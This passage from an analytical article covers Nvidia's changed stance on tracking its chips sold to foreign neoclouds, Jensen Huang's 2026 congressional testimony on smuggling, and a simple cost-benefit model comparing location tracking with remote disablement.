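Nvidia had previously resisted new controls. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lobbying successfully to keep chip restrictions out of the previous year's defence bill, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript from Decoding Fox News (2026). Nvidia was much more receptive to controls in its announcement of 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face House investigators. It required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, supported legislation to give the new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, and expressed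 confidence in Congress to decide which chips could go to countries of concern.

Huang went further in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), saying he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promising to share information with the government. He still denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

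Nvidia also had less to lose in China by this point. In August 2025 a tracking requirement could have confirmed the regulator's suspicions and led Nvidia to lose H20 orders, but by November 2026 the company was no longer counting on any. Huang hasn't given up on the market, though, and told the committee that older American chips should be able to compete abroad if the government permitted it.

The new position covers tracking chips but not disabling them. Nvidia has not withdrawn its August 2025 objection to kill switches, and Fleet Intelligence has no shutdown function. But the company had defended monitoring software partly on the grounds that it was optional, and it will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that some customers or countries might not accept the tool.

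### Tracking, disablement and smuggling as commercial risks

Tracking may lose a chipmaker some orders, but it also makes the company less likely to be found to have supplied smugglers. The direct penalty for supplying a banned customer can be fairly small. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei in breach of US export rules. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income in its latest quarter, or about $300 million every ten hours.

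Tighter rules would cost the company far more. The US government could stop granting licences for a region where many chips had gone missing, or Congress could restrict sales the company had hoped to keep. Senator Tim Scott asked at the hearing whether American companies could be trusted with such technology without "perpetual oversight". A scandal also takes up management's time, and executives can lose their jobs over it.

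Suppose a security feature drives away a fraction w of the chipmaker's yearly sales in a region. A smuggling scandal would halt all sales there for h years, and the feature lowers the yearly chance of such a halt by Δp. The feature pays for itself if

Δp × h > w

The size of the market does not matter, because it affects the gain and the loss equally. The table uses illustrative figures for w.

| Feature | Sales lost (w) | Cut in yearly risk needed, six-month halt | Cut in yearly risk needed, one-year halt |
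|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 2% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Disablement, if buyers mostly accept it | 10% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Disablement, if governments discourage purchases | 35% | 70 points | 35 points |

If tracking cut the yearly risk of a six-month halt from 10 percent to 5 percent, it would be worth losing 2 percent of sales. Disablement would have to cut the risk by 20 points to pay for itself, which is impossible when the whole risk is 10 percent. It would also have to improve on tracking, which already gives the chipmaker records to show investigators. Disablement would reduce smuggling further by making stolen chips less valuable, but most of that benefit would go to the government.

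A chipmaker has more reason to add a disablement feature if Washington approves more sales in return. It might still refuse if buyers elsewhere would suspect that their own chips had the same feature. Chinese officials suspected this of the H20 when the idea was only a proposal in Congress.

A chipmaker also risks more by adopting a feature alone than by adopting it with its rivals. If only Nvidia tracked its chips, an annoyed customer could buy from AMD or rent Google's TPUs. A law covering every American chipmaker would leave that customer to accept the feature, turn to Chinese suppliers or do without. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to support a tracking law now that it has imposed tracking on its own customers. But every American chipmaker has a reason to oppose a disablement law, because it would give Huawei a selling point none of them could match.
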